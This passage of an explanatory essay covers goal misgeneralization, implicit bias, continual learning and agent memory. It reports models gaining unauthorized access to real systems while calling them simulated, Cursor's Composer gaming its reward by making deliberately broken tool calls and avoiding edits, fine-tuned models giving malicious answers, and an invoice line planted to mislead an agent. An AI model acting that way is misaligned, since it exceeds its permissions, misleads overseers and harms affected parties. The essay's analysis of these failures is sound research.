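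"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also describes agents trained with the coin in a random place in some training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved the results, and doing it in more levels helped further.

A rough calculation shows why so few levels can be enough. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication with 100,000 training levels, the standard agent got 59.1% of the coins. A baseline agent got 55.5%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent that misses 41% of the coins in 2% of its levels loses about 0.8% of its reward. Training can reduce even this small loss, but when the coin is always at the end, there is no loss to reduce, however many levels the agent plays.

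*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to learn to find coins anywhere. The training levels didn't have to cover every position, as long as they separated the coin from the end of the level. The paper's maze task needed much more variety. Cheese always lay somewhere near the top right corner during training, and agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large. Whoever prepares the training data also has to know which coincidences to break, and a company's records may contain hundreds.

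These failures recurred with different random seeds, so chance doesn't explain them. In one test, an agent had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, though its training had given it no reason to prefer color to shape. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals like these when the substitutes are simpler than the intended goal or easier to make progress on.

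The CoinRun agent's goal is unclear, and saying that it wanted to reach the end of the level is a convenient description of its behavior. When researchers let it pass through the end wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases. But its value function was highest just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on that function.

### Does gradient descent favor the good solution?

Sutton claims that nothing in gradient descent favors solutions that generalize. His claim is about problems with several solutions, and he told Patel that finding a problem's only solution doesn't count as generalization. When a network picks the good solution from several, he credits the researchers for adjusting the system until it did.

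But gradient descent does have preferences. Suppose a program predicts the reward in CoinRun from two signals, a coin of strength 1 and a wall of strength 3:

v = w_coin × x_coin + w_wall × x_wall.

In training, both signals are always present and the reward is always 10, so any weights with w_coin + 3w_wall = 10 fit perfectly. If both weights start at zero, each step of gradient descent changes them in the ratio 1 to 3, and they end up at 1 and 3. The program then assigns a value of 1 to a coin alone and 9 to a wall alone. Training reliably reaches this solution out of infinitely many, but the result depends on which signal is stronger, not on which one earned the reward. If the training data also includes a coin alone, worth 10, and a wall alone, worth 0, the only solution is w_coin = 10 and w_wall = 0.

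Researchers call such a preference the *implicit bias* of training. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of this bias comes from gradient descent by comparing that method with "guess and check", which draws random weights until some fit the data. The study uses simplified networks that reconstruct a table of numbers from fewer measurements than the table has entries. The true table follows a simple pattern, and the test uses only measurements that the training data left open.

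As certain networks get wider, guess and check provably becomes no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. Earlier proofs show that gradient descent generalizes well in such networks, so it does favor the good solution in them, and Sutton is wrong. Guess and check provably becomes perfect as linear networks get deeper, so in those networks the architecture is enough to generalize well. For ordinary networks, the experiments conflict. One group found guess and check about as good as gradient descent, and another found it worse, especially in wide networks.

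Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, strengthen the case for architecture. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d could explain the data. Somebody then picks at random among all the weight settings of a larger network, of width W and depth D, that fit n examples. Up to constants and logarithms, the chance of an error on a new input is at most

wdWD / n.

With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about nine million weights. A small network fits inside a large one in a huge number of ways, so simple explanations take up far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes much other work showing that common architectures are sharply skewed toward simple functions.

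This also weakens Sutton's suggestion that a network may get things right because there is only one way to solve the problem. Large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, as Madhow and Wang point out, so they nearly always have other ways to fit the data.

A preference for simple rules helps only if the right rule is simple. Madhow and Wang's bound covers new inputs of the same kind as the training data, and running right in CoinRun works on those inputs. Under distribution shift, a preference for simple rules can hurt performance. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), plain gradient descent separated two classes of data with a straight line, while Adam, a widely used variant, learned a curved boundary closer to the best possible one. Adam also did better on data with misleading correlations.

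Sutton's claim is too strong as he put it, because both the optimizer and the architecture can favor solutions that generalize. But neither contains information about which of two equally good rules the designer meant. People also chose today's architectures and optimizers largely by seeing what worked, which is more or less what he said.

### Training one bad habit

Before fine-tuning, a language model already has a bias toward simple rules, but it has also learned much more from text, including what carelessness and malice look like. A narrow set of fine-tuning examples may therefore fit several broad descriptions, such as "careless" or "malicious".

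In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer had a security flaw and didn't mention it. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were harmful or malicious, including the claim that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. Fine-tuning on sequences of numbers with bad associations, such as 666, also caused it.

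The coding examples fit both a narrow rule, to write flawed code, and a broad one, to harm the user. When Betley and colleagues kept the same code but had the user ask for insecure examples, for instance for teaching, they found no similar effect. Like moving the coin, changing the request separates the two rules, because giving flawed code to someone who asked for it implies no ill will.

The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original eight test questions were chosen for their interesting answers, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 preregistered questions. With 240 prompts of their own, they reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. In three others, it was significant with one random seed but not the other, so chance seems to play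 a part here too.

The effect also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided any detectable effect and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Betley and colleagues had been less hopeful about this remedy after studying a 32-billion-parameter model, where the effect was harder to separate from learning the task.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer one of several explanations for why the habit spreads. They treat it as ordinary generalization by similarity. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training examples in the model's internal representation. Prompts closer to the training examples tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Changing the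 format of the examples while keeping their content, such as rewriting medical advice as code, reduced the effect by 52.5% on average.

Others think that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona the model already had. When *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) blocked a small part of a model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning, harmful answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But Li and colleagues doubt that one persona explains every case. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice produced very similar internal changes, but the changes from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still describes the cause as contested.

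Training doesn't seem to produce a narrow solution easily, if one exists. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that fit the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. A company that fine-tunes an agent on the records of careless clerks therefore has some reason to test it on other work, although these studies mostly used deliberately bad examples rather than careless ones.

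### When models took real systems for simulations

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models kept working competently on the assigned task for hours, so a loss of ability hardly explains the unauthorized access.

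Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognize a real system when Anthropic showed them individual pieces of that evidence without the history. In reruns with clearer evidence, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model also drew the wrong conclusion. It stopped when it realized its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on.

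Claude Opus 4.7 instead recognized that it had reached a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In reruns, adding evidence that the business was real hardly changed how often the model engaged with the system (67%, compared with 69% before). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a forceful note from the operator cut it to zero.

Anthropic blames two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Milder forms occurred during training but did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic thinks one decision probably contributed. Some of its training tasks are deliberately impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy,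 and now considers that a mistake. On a 1-to-10 scale where lower is better, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, while the final Mythos 5 averaged 4.1.

A gap in training coverage may explain the incidents, but Anthropic's findings don't establish this. Many training environments are simulations, so signs of an exercise and the absence of real victims may have occurred together as reliably as the coin and the wall did. Anthropic suggests that its models may assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. The benefit of more varied alignment training is also consistent with this explanation.

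Stronger evidence that the system was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, so a mistaken belief that it was simulated can't be the whole explanation. In certain computer-use tasks late in training, Claude Opus 5 excused risky acts by calling the environment simulated in 0.21% of episodes, compared with 0.14% for Mythos 5. Yet when later run through a simulated version of the security test, Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Because the test environment really was simulated, neither of these last two figures is a good estimate of what the models would do to a real system.

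Anthropic had never run a security exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and that could not be solved by permitted means.

### Stopping to ask

The agent in the $45,000 case could have stopped at the pending approval and asked someone. To do that reliably, an agent has to detect that something is wrong and change its next action in response.

Engineers can compare retrained copies of a network and treat disagreement among them as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. D'Amour and colleagues' networks disagreed with each other about twice as often on photographs of objects in unusual settings as on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. But the method only works if the copies make different choices. The CoinRun agents ran to the right whichever seed the researchers used, so comparing them would probably have given no warning.

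Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether language-model agents stop when they should. They built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single flaw, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two contradictory records, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore fails one task in every pair.

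Across 17 models, the agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the sound tasks but stopped or asked on only 59.1% of the flawed ones. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Contradictory evidence, the flaw the invoice agent faced, was the hardest. On average, the models got both tasks right in only 28% of those pairs.

When a flaw came to light only during the task, the agent had already received the warning sign in a tool result in 74% of failures and had carried on anyway, so more searching would not have prevented most of these failures. Some agents canceled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. The agents were also no more likely to stop when a task would change something, such as deleting a file, than when it only called for a report.

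Language models have already encountered contradictory records in training, so adding more would probably do little unless the training also showed an agent stopping or rewarded it for doing so. Newer Claude and Gemini models in the test got more pairs right than older ones mainly because they stopped more reliably on the flawed tasks, with gains of 13 and 22 points. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more of the sound tasks but got worse at stopping.

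Developers also have a commercial reason to discourage models from asking questions. Mythos 5's final training penalized unnecessary requests for clarification, and Anthropic's employees found that version much more usable than the one that had also been trained to accept failure.

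## Can an agent learn what it lacks after deployment?

An agent that stops to ask usually gets an answer. Suppose it asks about the $45,000 invoice, and a clerk replies that Procurement has to review professional services above $25,000. The agent can now route this invoice correctly, but whether it has to ask again about a similar invoice next week depends on where it stores the answer.

### Four ways to keep a correction

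What an agent learns after deployment can stay in the model's input, go into a written note, or change the network's weights. To change the weights, a developer can retrain one shared model on data from all its users, or each agent can update its own weights as it works.

| Route | What stores the correction | When it takes effect | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The current input | At the next step | The person using that session |
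| Written memory | Notes that the software adds to later inputs | As soon as the agent retrieves the note | Everyone whose agents read the same notes |
| Pooled retraining | Weights shared by all users | After hours or months | All users, if the correction holds for them |
| Continual updates from one stream | One agent's own weights | At once, in principle | That agent and any copies of it |

In-context learning is the quickest method, because the clerk's message enters the history and can affect the agent's next action. But the history has a limited length. If each invoice takes 5,000 tokens of documents and query results, a context of a million tokens holds 200 invoices. After that, the software has to drop or summarize part of the history.

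A written note lasts longer, and a person can read, correct or delete it. Its weakness is that the agent may fail to look it up, as happened with the new rule in the $45,000 case.

### How Cursor retrains on its users

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept.

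Jain explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If people would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The training method needs actions that the current model chose itself. Each time Cursor changes the weights, it therefore has to put the new version in front of users and collect fresh data. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

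The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

Cursor later used the same approach for its programming agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the result before releasing it. In a comparison on live users, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor trains on real users partly because a programmer is much harder to simulate than the programmer's computer.

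The feedback is noisy, so each update needs a large batch, in which other users' feedback can outweigh one user's, as Javed complained. If one company in 1,000 has the new threshold and nothing in the input identifies the company, the pooled data favor the old routing by 999 to 1. Cursor is looking into versions of Composer for particular organizations. These would reduce such conflicts, but each version would have less data to learn from.

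### Why one new example can damage old knowledge

An agent that updated its weights from its own work would avoid those conflicts. Javed told Sequoia Capital that anyone can try this today by updating all of a model's weights after a single example, but that this damages what the model had already learned, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

Two weights are enough to show it. Suppose a program scores how strongly a large invoice calls for Procurement:

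score = w_service × x_service + w_consulting × x_consulting.

The feature x_service is 1 for any service invoice, including consulting and cleaning, while x_consulting is 1 only for consulting invoices. Both weights start at 0, so the program initially sends neither kind to Procurement.

Then a clerk corrects one consulting invoice, whose score should have been 1. Gradient descent changes each active weight by the error times a step size. With a step size of 0.5, both weights rise to 0.5, and the consulting score becomes 1. The score of a cleaning invoice also rises, from 0 to 0.5, although the clerk didn't correct any cleaning invoices.

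The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new one. Training on both invoices together gives weights of 0 and 1, which score both correctly. For a large language model, every substantial update can require retraining on a huge amount of old data. Oak Lab wants its agents to learn without storing any old data.

### A separate step size for each weight

Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable." The first part of his cure is to give every weight its own step size, which the network also learns. Suppose the step size is 0.05 for w_service and 0.95 for w_consulting. The clerk's correction then moves the weights to 0.05 and 0.95. The consulting score is 1 again, but this time the cleaning score is only 0.05.

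The agent still has to find these step sizes. One way is to compare each change in a weight with the changes just before it. The weight's step size grows if the changes keep going in the same direction, since that means its steps have been too small, and shrinks if they keep undoing each other. A weight that affects many kinds of invoice gets pulled back and forth, so it ends up with small steps. Sutton expects this to happen to most of a network's weights, so that a new example changes only the few that it should.

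Small steps also slow learning. If the company later extends its rule to all services, each corrected cleaning invoice closes only 5% of the remaining gap, so the program needs 14 corrections to get halfway. It can learn faster only if the step size grows again, which also takes several corrections.

Javed said that many researchers explored similar ideas between 2016 and 2018 but gave the learner many related problems to practice on. A deployed agent must learn both its job and its step sizes from a single stream of experience.

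### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues measured this loss in three settings.

The first used ImageNet, photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. A network learned to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 images. It was then tested on 200 others before moving on to a new pair. The pairs don't get harder over time, so a network that still learns as well should score about the same. With ordinary training, the network got up to 88% right on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixels.

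The second experiment ruled out forgetting as the cause, because the network kept training on all the old classes of images as it received new ones. It started with five classes and received five more at a time until it had 100. At first, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, so its earlier learning helped. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

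The third was a simulated robot shaped like an ant, which learned to walk with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that developers also use on language models. Even when the floor and the task stayed the same, its walking improved for only about 3 million time steps and then got much worse. After 20 million, it failed in every episode.

In the failing networks, many units (artificial neurons) had gone dormant, and others had become very similar to each other. A unit whose output is stuck at zero gets no gradient, so ordinary training can't revive it. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues found an earlier warning sign. By the time a new task begins, the loss function no longer has curvature in most of the directions that matter, which makes gradient descent ineffective.

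It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Dohare and colleagues used small networks because their study took thousands of times as much computation as a single training run. In a test with handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity, though even the largest lost some. The loss may also not appear over a small number of tasks, which would be consistent with the agents that trained in five text environments in turn with little trouble. An invoice agent that learns a few dozen new rules a year may not lose plasticity for a long time.

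### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy is to keep replacing a few of the least useful units during ordinary training. This is also the second part of Sutton's cure.

1. Give the network small random weights, and set the age and utility of every hidden unit to 0.
2. For each new example, make a prediction, measure the loss and adjust the weights by gradient descent.
3. Add 1 to each unit's age and update its utility u:

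   u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w_out|,

   where h is the unit's output and w_out are the weights that carry it to the next layer.
4. In each layer, count the units above a minimum age, such as 1,000 updates. Multiply that number by a tiny replacement rate and add the result to a running total.
5. When the total passes 1, take the unit with the lowest utility among those old enough. Give it new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0, reset its age and utility, and subtract 1 from the total.

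The outgoing weights start at 0 so that the new unit doesn't disturb the network's answers, and the minimum age gives it time to become useful. A layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001 gets about one new unit every 200 updates.

The method did best on the ImageNet pairs and closed the gap on the 100 classes. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it also kept the ant improving. The results are less clear-cut than Dohare and colleagues' conclusion that lasting plasticity requires a steady supply of randomness. The penalty on large weights adds no randomness, yet a network trained with it kept improving on the ImageNet pairs for at least 5,000 tasks.

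Replacing units could also be risky for an agent that must handle rare situations. A unit's utility is a running average that falls to less than 1% of its value after 500 updates without use. A unit that matters for only one invoice in 10,000 therefore looks useless almost all the time, and the network might replace it before the agent next needs it.

### What Oak Lab has shown

The evidence for continual backpropagation comes from the University of Alberta, predates Oak Lab, and covers image classifiers and a simulated robot. In the next couple of years, Sutton and Javed hope to combine continual backpropagation with learned step sizes so that one network both keeps its old knowledge and stays able to learn.

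Continual learning in deep networks is the second of 12 steps in the Alberta Plan, a research program Sutton set out in 2022. The later steps cover how an agent finds its own abstractions and plans with them.

### Do the weights have to change?

Javed accepts that new context changes what a model does, but he points out that the model learned beforehand how to respond to each kind of context. In his view, a model that reads the clerk's correction is only using what it had already learned. Patel is more hopeful about in-context learning. Nobody designed it. It appeared because training rewarded models for predicting long sequences, and he thinks something as flexible could develop over much longer periods if information could pass from one context window to the next. Researchers have also told him that the most naive alternative, fine-tuning a model on everything it observes, doesn't work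 well.

In principle, a model with fixed weights can still learn by writing a program that learns, just as a computer with fixed circuits can train a neural network. For the biologist's slides, an agent could collect her labels, train a small classifier on them and call it as a tool. The disagreement is therefore about how much of a job an agent can capture in notes and programs. The October rule takes one sentence to write down, but it may be impossible to write down how to grip a wet plate well.

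### Learning a new game

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, tests how well an agent learns something new on the spot. The agent enters a small video game and sees a 64 × 64 grid of colored cells and a list of legal actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. The commercial models' weights don't change during the test, so whatever they learn about a game has to be in their context or notes.

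*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In one common failure, a model saw correctly what an action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results released on December 4.

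| Model | Standard software | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The columns differ mainly in what the model keeps from one move to the next. With the standard software, it keeps only the notes it writes. The developer's features also preserve its earlier reasoning and condense the history when it gets long. The older GPT-5.6 Sol's score had risen from 7.8% to 38.3% with the same change, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. So a model's notes can omit much of its reasoning, and a low score doesn't show that it needed new weights.

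Better use of the record can help just as much. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with this method and 13.33% without it. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the researchers reran games that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

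GPT-6 Astra built similar programs when it had a place to run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find paths, added combat and then the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what it saw. These programs are close to a counterexample to Javed's claim that no system plans with abstractions it discovered for itself. Javed's examples of abstractions that current systems can't form include the private terms elite athletes invent for their movements. Astra invented its own shorthand for the games. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

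With the developer's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence for Patel's side, at least for worlds with fixed rules that an agent can test quickly. The rules in an accounts department change, and an agent can't test them quickly.

Some of the progress may also come from training on this kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. The model quadrupled the previous record on ARC-AGI-3 but improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. When one of those games combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor.

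### Robots and longer periods of use

Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 benchmark that tests what language models can carry over from practice. Nine models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid. Each model got five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself, then was tested in scenes with different layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100 and completed 61 of its 100 trials. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials the models put a total of only five dishes in the rack.

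Gripping was a persistent problem, as Javed's argument about pronouncing "Paris" would suggest. Saved instructions can specify that a robot should pick up the plate, but they are a poor way to store how hard it should squeeze. Changing the weights is only one possible remedy, though. In a separate test with real robot arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts. With new control software that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10.

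None of these tests follows an agent through weeks of work. Cursor's figures come closest, since successive versions of Composer serve real users, but the figures are for a shared model, so we can't tell from them whether it got better at any one company's work.

Dwarkesh Patel predicted in December 2025 that laboratories would release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. Neither OpenAI's memory features nor Cursor meets Sutton's standard. OpenAI's memory features let a model build on its earlier reasoning for longer, but they don't change its weights. Cursor does change the weights, but for all users at once.

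### Mistakes, false lessons and drift

An agent that learns from scores has to try things that may be wrong. Tab tries out suggestions on working programmers, who can ignore bad ones. An invoice agent's mistakes do more harm, and it has few chances to learn from them at a single company. Suppose suppliers accept the outcome of a disputed bill 80% of the time when Procurement handles it and 70% of the time when the legal department does. By the usual statistical standards, the agent needs to send about 290 bills to each department to detect the difference. At 40 disputed bills a month, this takes more than 14 months and causes about 29 avoidable complaints.

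An agent with fixed weights that keeps its results in a file needs just as many tries as one that updates its weights, because both lack evidence. If a clerk tells the agent which desk is better, it can skip nearly all of those tries.

Feedback can also teach an agent the wrong thing. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken calls on purpose in tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask questions when an edit was risky, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It made fewer and fewer edits until engineers noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, but both flaws were in how Cursor turned events into a score, so annoyed users alone could not have corrected them. An agent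 with fixed weights can't learn habits from rewards, but it can still write down a wrong conclusion and follow it.

Other people may deliberately teach the agent something false. Suppose a dishonest supplier adds a line to its invoice saying that its bills no longer need Procurement's review, and the agent believes it. If the claim stays in the current context, the damage ends with that session. If the agent saves it as a note, it will let every later bill from that supplier skip review until someone deletes the note. If the claim has changed the weights, it can't be deleted like a note, and restoring an older copy of the weights also removes everything else the agent has learned since. Pooled retraining weakens the effect of one false report by mixing it with thousands of honest ones, but any false lesson the model still learns reaches every customer.

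Test results also go out of date as an agent learns. Cursor tests each version of Composer before releasing it, and a new version every five hours would mean about 1,750 a year. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of passing the tests despite a serious new fault, the chance of releasing at least one such version in a year would be 83%. Agents that changed their weights after every observation would be even harder to test. If 10,000 companies each had one, there would soon be 10,000 different networks, all of them still changing.

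An agent's behavior also drifts if its weights are fixed but it has a memory. Its weights may be the same in September and March, but by March its input can include hundreds of notes that no tester has seen. The company can at least read those notes and remove the wrong ones, which nobody can do with a lesson spread across billions of weights.
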